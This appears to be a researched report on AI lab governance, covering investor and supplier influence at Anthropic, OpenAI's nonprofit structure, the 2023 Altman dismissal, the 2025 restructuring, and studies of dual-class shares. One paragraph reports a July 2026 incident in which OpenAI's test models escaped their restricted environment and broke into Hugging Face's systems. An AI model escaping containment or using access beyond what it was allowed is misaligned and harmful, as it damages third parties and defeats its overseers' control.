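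The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Amazon's rights at Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion through notes that could convert into non-voting stock. It could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues and raise concerns with the company. The CMA deleted the list of issues from the public version at the companies' request.

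Amazon told the CMA that it had not acquired material influence. CCIA (2024), a technology industry group, took the same view, pointing out that Amazon had a minority stake and no exclusive deal. The CMA held that rights to consult and advise could, in principle, contribute to material influence, and that a computing contract could too if it made the lab dependent enough for the supplier to affect the lab's policy.

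The CMA never decided whether Amazon had reached that level. It had no power to take the case further because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant UK market. Anthropic has grown so much since then that its size in the UK would probably no longer prevent the CMA from considering the question. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation either (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024).

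The CMA concluded that Microsoft, the main investor in OpenAI, had had material influence over the lab since 2019, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. MLex's *Microsoft-OpenAI relationship detailed in text of UK watchdog's merger analysis* (2025) quotes the CMA as describing a "high degree" of material influence, which stopped short of control over OpenAI's commercial policy. Because Microsoft had not moved up to the next level of control, there was no new merger to review. Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports that, according to the CMA, this did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

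The CMA found that a minority investor can have substantial influence over an AI lab, even if investors did not choose the lab's board. The finding does not apply directly to Anthropic. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years, while Anthropic has always been free to buy cloud services from Amazon's competitors. The CMA was also concerned with commercial policy, and an investor might influence a lab's prices and products without affecting its safety tests.

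### Evidence of pressure on safety

Public accounts of Anthropic's contracts describe investors' rights, but none shows an investor using one to hurry a release or weaken a test. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no pressure exists. Conversations between a lab and its suppliers are private, and the published contracts omit many of the terms that would matter most. Pressure might also leave no trace, because executives who know that Google's money depends on revenue can take that into account without Google raising it.

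Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October filing is the nearest thing to evidence of an effect. He thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business. If he is right, people who would never have a meaningful vote had already influenced how Anthropic described its priorities. But a company can soften its language for investors without changing what it does, and lawyers who draft such documents have their own reasons to avoid bold promises.

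Investors could also push for more caution. At the offer price, Amazon's shares alone were worth about $160 billion, and Amazon sells Claude to its own cloud customers. A serious accident would hurt both its investment and its cloud business. But Amazon would bear only a small part of the harm to the public, so its interest in safety is narrower than the interest the Trust exists to serve.

### Whether Anthropic can refuse a supplier

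Anthropic's best defense is that it does not depend on any one of these companies. It buys computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, leases equipment from Broadcom and has a supply agreement with AMD. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts eighteen relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts, including a commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai. Google, Amazon and AMD together still offer at most $27.5 billion in financing, about a ninth of Anthropic's cash after the listing. Anthropic could turn down all of it and still pay the coming year's bill.

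The suppliers have reasons to avoid a dispute too. Google and Amazon together expect more than $230 billion from Anthropic, and both own large stakes in it that would lose value if they fought with it publicly.

This defense works better against a financier than a supplier. Anthropic can decline Google's next $10 billion, but it cannot cancel the $121.3 billion contract just because Google makes an unwelcome demand. Replacing a supplier also takes time. FTC staff warned that technical barriers make it hard for a lab to move between clouds, and Anthropic orders capacity well before it needs it.

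SpaceXAI can withdraw the most abruptly. Either it or Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for the capacity once it is all running. SpaceXAI did not buy stock at the listing, and its leverage does not depend on shares, so no voting waiver could reduce it.

Competition among suppliers protects Anthropic only from demands they don't all share. If Google insisted on a special favor, Amazon would gladly take the business. But they all earn more when Anthropic uses more computing power, so none has an obvious reason to compete for Anthropic's business by offering to pay for slower growth.

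## What happened at OpenAI, where investors did not choose the board?

OpenAI spent more than six years under a stricter voting waiver than Anthropic's. Its investors put in billions of dollars but elected none of its directors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting the investors, and four days later it reinstated him.

### The 2019 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders believed they needed billions of dollars for computing power, so they created a for-profit partnership that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company and described its main rules:

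- The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees had a claim on profits but no say in choosing directors.
- The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.
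- Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. The warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

By late 2023, Microsoft owned 49% of the business, other investors and employees owned 49%, and the nonprofit owned 2%, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2023). The nonprofit had full control, so the wedge between its control and its ownership was about 98 percentage points, roughly twice that of Anthropic's founders today. But the 2% understates the nonprofit's financial interest, because it was also entitled to all profits above the caps.

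Microsoft had influence through its contracts instead. It invested $13 billion in three deals, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports from later court testimony that the deals gave Microsoft a license to sell OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI, and a part in "major decisions" that affected commercial use of the technology. The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI.

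### Four days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. In a statement quoted by Fan and Nguyen, the board said it dismissed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

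Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. He later testified that the board should have contacted OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But the directors did not need Microsoft's permission, and up to this point the structure worked as its designers intended. Fortune (2023) pointed out that unhappy shareholders at an ordinary company could have voted the directors out.

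Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Altman told them he would want a new board and governance structure if he came back, according to press reports that Fortune (2023) cited that Sunday. Some investors also asked lawyers whether they could sue. Paul Weitzel, a law professor, told Reuters the investors would have a "weak case", because the law gives directors wide latitude even when their decisions go badly. By Monday, neither the investors' requests nor the possibility of a lawsuit had persuaded the board to reinstate Altman.

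Microsoft's most effective way to put pressure on the board was to hire OpenAI's staff. Nadella testified that within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, The American Bazaar reported. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, who had resigned in protest, to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. It also offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so the new department could probably have resumed much of the work quickly.

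By Monday, November 20, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The directors could not replace 700 specialists, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat more credible.

Many employees also stood to lose money. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put in doubt an imminent sale of employees' shares to buyers led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The planned purchases could reach $1 billion or more, according to The Information. If employees had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, though some had far more stock than others.

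Some employees signed the letter for reasons other than money. According to a report on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or fear that the company would collapse, but the letter does not show who signed for which reason.

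Late on Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever voted for the reinstatement and later testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Three of the four directors who had approved the dismissal left the board. Plans for the share sale resumed.

Investors thus got the chief executive they wanted and a largely new board without casting a vote. The waiver had kept them from using votes to pressure the directors, but the pressure came through the staff instead. Minor Myers, another law professor, had told Reuters during the crisis that employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did. Microsoft's part was less direct but important, and its influence continued afterward. At a civil trial in 2026, jurors saw text messages in which Altman and Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed possible new directors, though Microsoft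 still had no right to choose any.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

The board that took over formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, they found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about unsafe products, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances. They also concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

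The review also criticized the directors for acting quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had not expected to destabilize the company. OpenAI released only a summary of the review, and the new board had a reason to welcome the findings because they supported its decision to keep Altman.

More evidence came out in 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. Sutskever testified about a report he had written for the other directors before the dismissal, in which he described "a consistent pattern of lying" by Altman and an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies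 About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Other witnesses also described a loss of trust. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board had offered little justification for it (Quartz, 2026).

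The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so it never decided who was right. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

WilmerHale's finding and the testimony can be reconciled. The directors had stopped believing what the chief executive told them about the company; they were not trying to stop a particular model that they thought dangerous. McCauley testified that the structure only worked if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. Part-time directors who get their reports on safety tests from the chief executive cannot enforce a safety commitment if they doubt those reports.

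The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether an independent board could delay a profitable model. Employees might have accepted a three-month delay much more calmly than the sudden loss of their chief executive. A board that had prepared better and explained itself might also have kept more of them on its side. But a failed attempt to dismiss a chief executive makes later threats of dismissal less credible, and any later OpenAI board knows that the 2023 attempt failed.

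### Money and the plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's need for money kept growing. Investors valued it at $157 billion in October 2024, and by January 2025 it was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of $340 billion. In December 2024, it proposed to turn the business into a PBC that would run itself. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

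According to press accounts, investors in the October 2024 round could turn their investment into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could reportedly reduce its 2025 commitment if the restructuring was not complete by the end of that year. If those accounts are right, investors who could not elect a director still set deadlines for OpenAI to change the rules that bound them.

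Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, makes a similar point without relying on those terms. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody ever looked at the structure of OpenAI's for-profit arm and judged it the best possible. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and its need for funds then limited what it could become.

But OpenAI could not make the change by itself, because a charity controlled the business. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, in this case all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. A coalition of advocates and former employees urged them both to intervene, arguing in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that giving up control would violate the nonprofit's duty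 to its beneficiaries.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the "engagement and prompting" of the two attorneys general. Officials tend to take credit in press releases, and Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign were also pressuring OpenAI at the time. But OpenAI needed the two offices not to object, which gave them leverage that Musk and the campaigners lacked.

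### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. Most of this table comes from *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), in which the advocates at Not For Private Gain compared the new structure with the old one.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints all directors and can block unsafe releases |
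| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, on reported figures | 26%, plus possible extra shares |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Broad, through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Narrower, but with specific written terms |

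The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, slightly more than the Foundation's. Microsoft also gained rights to technology developed after AGI, and its returns were no longer capped. It stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported. As at Anthropic, the largest outside investor has a long contract as well as shares.

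Investors got the caps on their returns removed but did not gain the power to appoint directors. This suggests that they cared more about removing the caps than about choosing the board, although the attorneys general may also have left them no choice about the board.

The Foundation appoints every director of the new company, and can remove any of them, through a special class of stock called Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N). Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need about 67 of the remaining 74 percentage points, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Even if they removed a director for being too cautious, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

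The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on safety:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it to go ahead.
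- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a cut in its own power to appoint directors.

The first of these terms is much stricter than the balancing that an ordinary PBC's directors must do. California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over the agreement without any action by shareholders, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

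OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", and part of the committee's authority comes from an unpublished September 2024 document. If OpenAI applied the phrase only to the final tests before a release, the rule might not cover decisions about how fast to train new models or whether to sell them to an army.

Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the Foundation has a financial stake in the company it oversees, which could make it reluctant to put safety first. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost it about $10 billion that it could otherwise spend on curing diseases. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warned that this could lead the Foundation to favor speed.

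### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards. In May 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The other seven would have had to decide, as Foundation directors, whether to remove themselves from the company's board.

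The attorneys general foresaw this problem and gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI instead added two people, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board, and that he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment, about a month before the deadline, appears to meet the condition.

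Two independent directors are better than one, but they are still a small minority. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI must train those directors annually on their separate duties. The training may help them recognize a conflict, but it does not remove it.

### How the safety committee has used its powers

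When OpenAI announced the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business.

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is the best answer to that criticism. He said under oath that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is direct evidence that a body chosen without investors' votes has slowed OpenAI's releases. But OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A one-week delay that management was happy to accept would show much less than a three-month delay that lost OpenAI a large contract.

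Under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and in most cases Altman or someone acting for him then decides whether to release it. The committee can step in, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

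An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of this arrangement. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but concluded they did not need to stop it. It is not public whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings, although OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. A right to halt releases offers little protection against a model that causes harm before release, unless the committee learns of the danger in time.

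Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements point by point in September and judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with three commitments: putting the mission first on safety, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It rated most of the others compliant or presumed compliant, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. The advocates had opposed the restructuring, but they gave OpenAI credit for the delays that Kolter described.

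### Did nonprofit control fail?

The structure failed in 2023, when the directors made a decision within their powers but could not keep to it for a week. Fried and a co-author, Idan Reiter, argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The December 2024 plan is a second failure, and in some ways a worse one, because OpenAI's own leaders proposed to give up the control that the structure existed to protect, and no investor had to force the plan through with votes.

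The attorneys general then saved part of that control. Without them, the business would probably have become an ordinary PBC whose shareholders elected its directors, and no outside committee could have halted a release. The control they saved is narrower than OpenAI had promised in 2019, because the mission no longer comes first in decisions about prices, lobbying or who benefits from AGI.

The voting waiver contributed indirectly to this rescue. It could not protect the directors from their employees, but it had left control with a charity, so OpenAI could not hand that control to investors without involving public officials. If the founders had held the votes through a special class of shares, as founders do at many technology companies, they could have changed the arrangement without an attorney general representing the public.

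Public enforcement is also weakened by timing, because the two offices had the most leverage while OpenAI was waiting for their decision. They now receive reports and hold regular meetings, but they do not build or test OpenAI's technology, and they must notice a problem and be willing to go to court over it.

A public listing could bring the attorneys general back into the negotiation. In May 2026, International Business Times UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reported that OpenAI was aiming to go public in the last quarter of the year at a value of $1 trillion. By September, the reported plan was to list in 2027 or sooner. New shareholders would not gain the right to appoint directors as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock. But the Foundation's board can give up that stock, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. Fried expects that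 if the structure lowers the price investors will pay, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms, and those in office at the time would have to decide whether to refuse.

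## Does shielding managers from shareholders make companies more far-sighted or safer?

Economists have studied thousands of companies whose managers had some protection from shareholders. Most of the studies measure a company's value to its investors, and a few count workplace injuries. None tests whether a company kept a costly promise to the public, so they offer only indirect evidence about safety commitments.

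### Arguments for and against founder control

Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that founders want control mainly so that they can carry out plans that outsiders cannot yet judge. Shareholders who cannot tell whether a strategy is good may stop it too early. If the strategy works, every shareholder gains in proportion to their stake, so Goshen and Hamdani think the law should protect the founder's control as well as minority shareholders' money.

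The theory in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* covers only some safety decisions. It defines a vision as a strategy that the entrepreneur believes will earn more than the market expects. That could include delaying a model because an accident would ruin the company, but not delaying it purely to protect the public, because shareholders would never recover the cost of the delay. Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions of this second kind.

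Dorothy Lund, another law professor, defends non-voting shares on different grounds in *Nonvoting Shares and Efficient Corporate Governance* (2019). People who invest in hundreds of companies through an index fund know little about any of them and gain little by voting well. Lund expects these investors to choose non-voting shares, which tend to be cheaper. That leaves the votes with people who follow a company closely and, as Institutional Investor's *Too Uninformed to Vote* describes the argument, use them to raise the company's value.

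Lund's proposal would therefore increase the pressure on managers. Anthropic has done nearly the reverse of what Lund proposes. Amazon and Google, which know its business well, hold non-voting shares, while anyone can buy voting shares. In an earlier essay, *How Nonvoting Shares Can Help Promote Efficient Corporate Governance* (2017), Lund conceded that non-voting stock had in practice kept insiders in control.

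Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, well-known critics of permanent founder control, argue that its benefits fade over time. A founder may understand the business better than anyone when it goes public but much less well 20 years later. Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping control, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a survey of this research, Adams and Ferreira (2026) add that any protection for founders who are right also protects those who are wrong.

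CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a controlling founder may also expose a company to excessive risk in pursuit of a fanciful plan. It raises a similar concern about activist hedge funds, whose managers earn more when they take bigger gambles. A voting waiver can block a hedge fund's influence but leaves the founder in control.

### What investors pay for founder-controlled shares

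Technology companies adopted dual-class shares quite suddenly. In Ritter's data, 3 of the 53 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2014 had more than one class of shares, compared with 14 of 38 in 2015. The proportion has stayed above a fifth since. The largest companies are the most likely to have dual-class shares. Adams and Ferreira calculate that dual-class companies made up close to 95% of technology listings by value in 2025.

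Ritter also tracked how shares performed over the three years after listing. The last column of this table compares them with shares in established companies that had a similar size and ratio of accounting value to market price.

| Listed 1980–2024 | Companies | Average three-year return | Against the market | Against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
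| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

On the last measure, dual-class technology companies outperformed single-class ones by 21 points, while the gap in other industries was less than 2 points. This fits Goshen and Hamdani's theory, since outsiders find a new technology especially hard to judge. But three years is too short to show the decline that Bebchuk and Kastiel predict, and with only 309 companies, a few very large successes can raise the average.

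Studies that follow companies for longer do find a decline. They usually measure value with Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), whose results Adams and Ferreira report, paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class ones of similar size, industry and profitability. All had listed in the United States between 1980 and 2019. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20 and their partners 2.81, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted six years, and from the seventh year it became a discount of about 0.2 in q.

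Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early premium. Over the first eight years, insiders' average equity stake fell from 44% to 34%, and the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount appeared mainly at companies where this gap had widened. Anthropic's founders start with a gap of about 47 points, which their planned donations would widen.

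Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar cycle among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young ones traded at roughly 9% more than single-class companies, then lost more of their value as they matured. Investors seemed to expect this. Stock prices rose by about 3.5% when young companies introduced dual-class shares, but fell when mature companies did. Mature companies' stock rose by 4.4% when they returned to a single class.

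Belgium came closer to an experiment when its parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934. Dual-class companies had made up half the value of the country's stock exchange in 1930. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) found that abolition slightly hurt shareholders of companies that had been dual-class from the start, but helped shareholders of those that had become dual-class later. Adams and Ferreira welcome the evidence but caution that a new law's effects are hard to isolate because it moves many share prices at once. Late adopters were also not necessarily old companies.

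### Too many votes or too little money at stake?

A wide wedge can mean that a founder has many votes, little stock, or both. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) tried to separate the effects of votes and stock, using US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. These made up about 6% of the public companies in a standard database, and their insiders held on average 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits and less when insiders had more votes.

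The finding about votes is weaker than the one about cash-flow rights. Unusual companies may be more likely to choose dual-class shares, so the three economists tried to correct for this using traits from the time of listing, such as whether the company bore a person's name. After the correction, the effect of votes almost entirely lost statistical significance, while the effect of cash-flow rights generally survived. Adams and Ferreira doubt the correction, because a company named after its founder may differ in value for other reasons. They still conclude that the harm attributed to a wide gap between voting and cash-flow rights often comes from founders' small stakes.

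A large stake makes founders care about the share price, which is good for other shareholders but may make a lab less likely to keep an expensive promise to put safety ahead of profit. The donations that Anthropic's founders have pledged would weaken their financial incentives both to rush a model out and to avoid an accident that destroyed the company.

We cannot tell from Tobin's q which effect matters more. If a lab held back a profitable model to protect the public, its market value would probably fall, and the decision would count as bad management in a valuation study. The discount at older dual-class companies might come from waste, or partly from founders pursuing aims other than profit.

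### How protected founders spend money

*Incentives vs. Control*, a 2004 working paper by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, found that capital spending and combined spending on research and advertising rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their votes. Company value followed the same pattern. This is evidence against the idea that control makes founders more patient, since one would expect patient founders to invest more in research.

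A company can spend heavily on research and discover little, so results matter too. Kim and Michaely found that as dual-class companies aged, their innovation output declined relative to that of single-class companies. Their profit margins and labor productivity also declined, and they became slower to invest when opportunities arose. These findings support a temporary benefit better than a permanent one. Adams and Ferreira, however, list the effect on long-term investment as a question that needs more research.

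Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) found better results in an older group of 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998, often under a founding family. At companies where insiders then sold at least 2% of the equity, capital spending and profits rose relative to the rest of the industry. The researchers' explanation is that controlling shareholders became more willing to take risks with a company once less of their wealth was in it. That may be healthy at a cautious family manufacturer, but it could make an AI lab more willing to release a model early.

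Acquisitions show more clearly how protected managers respond to criticism. When a company announces an acquisition, its share price usually moves within days, while managers can still withdraw. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) examined 410 acquisitions by 189 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. They measured how far insiders' voting power exceeded their economic stake by dividing their percentage of votes by their percentage of cash-flow rights. This ratio averaged a little over 2.

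The buyer's shares beat expectations by about 1.4% on average in the five days around an announcement. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between companies, cut that by about one percentage point. For the quarter of deals that investors liked least, the researchers' model predicted that companies with the lowest ratios would withdraw 9.3% and those with the highest only 0.6%. That estimate is based on just 24 withdrawn deals.

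Masulis and colleagues also found that at companies with higher ratios, chief executives earned more and investors valued the company's cash and new capital spending less. As with Tobin's q, small stakes rather than large votes could explain some of this, because either one raises the ratio.

A safety-minded lab needs managers who can ignore a falling share price. In this study, managers with disproportionate voting power did so to complete acquisitions that investors thought wasteful. The same power could let managers sustain an unpopular safety delay, but nothing in the voting structure directs them to use it for safety.

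### Do protected chief executives stay longer?

Critics worry that nobody can remove a founder who goes wrong. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) tested this with 79 venture-backed dual-class companies, each matched to two single-class companies. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones. The difference came entirely from acquisitions, which ended many single-class chief executives' tenures. Chief executives resigned or were replaced by their boards at almost the same rate, 7.0% a year at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class ones.

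Adams and Ferreira reach a similar conclusion from a larger sample that includes 466 dual-class companies. Founders who were chief executive at listing and later stepped down did so after an average of 5.2 years at dual-class companies and 5.4 at single-class ones. In the same data, dual-class founders were slightly more likely to still be chief executive after seven years (75%, compared with 67% at single-class companies). That comparison leaves out companies that had failed or been bought by then.

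Some theorists even expect dual-class shares to make control easier to transfer. Suppose a founder owns 51% of an ordinary company and a more capable buyer wants control. The buyer must purchase half the company's future profits, and the founder, who knows more about those profits, can hold out for too high a price. If the founder's controlling votes come with only 10% of the profits, the two have much less to disagree about when setting a price. The evidence is mixed. About half of the 142 companies in the study of switches to dual-class shares had new owners by 2004, the same rate as similar single-class companies. In the newer venture-backed sample, however, buyers acquired 16% of dual-class companies and 32% of the others.

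Both results have limits when applied to AI safety. The buyer in these models is whoever can earn the most from the company, and that may not be the most careful owner. A founder who is removed as chief executive can also keep their votes. At Anthropic, the Trust's four directors could in principle outvote the other three and replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he would not automatically lose his say over Class F.

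### Strong founders get better terms

Founders do not receive dual-class shares at random, so simply comparing companies with and without them can mislead, a problem economists call selection bias. Suppose 20 of 100 new companies have exceptional founders and are worth $3 for each dollar of assets, while the other 80 are worth $2. If only those 20 founders demand dual-class shares and investors agree, dual-class companies will be worth 50% more per dollar of assets even if the shares make no difference.

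Founders do seem to bargain this way. Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov (2022) studied nearly 6,000 US listings from 1994 to 2019. Founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had more money to spend, since a founder who can raise money privately has less need to list. They also kept control more often after cloud computing reduced how much software companies had to raise. Founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a summary of the study, attributes much of the overall increase in dual-class listings to these companies.

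Matching companies by size and profit, as Cremers and colleagues did, removes only part of the bias, because a founder's talent does not appear in the accounts. Selection could also produce some of the later decline. A founder who privately expects bad years may sell shares first. The wedge would then widen before the company's value fell, but would not cause the fall.

The discounts that older studies found may also apply less to AI companies controlled by their founders, because family and media companies dominated the dual-class companies of 1995 to 2002. Among large and medium-sized US companies from 2001 to 2017, a founding family held the high-vote shares in 89% of dual-class cases, according to Anderson and colleagues (2023). Outside shareholders in those family companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without family control.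 The higher return might have been compensation for the risk of mistreatment, or the families might have been good managers.

### Managers protected from takeover

Studying state laws on hostile takeovers avoids much of the selection problem. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its board's wishes and often replaces the managers. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed laws that let boards obstruct such buyers for several years, mainly by blocking mergers and asset sales. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever they operated. Often a single worried company had lobbied for the law, but the others gained the same protection without choosing it.

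In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used this feature to compare factories that faced the same local economy. For example, if a Delaware corporation and a California corporation each owned a factory in New York, only the Delaware corporation's factory managers gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. The economists made this kind of comparison using 224,188 yearly records of US factories from 1976 to 1995.

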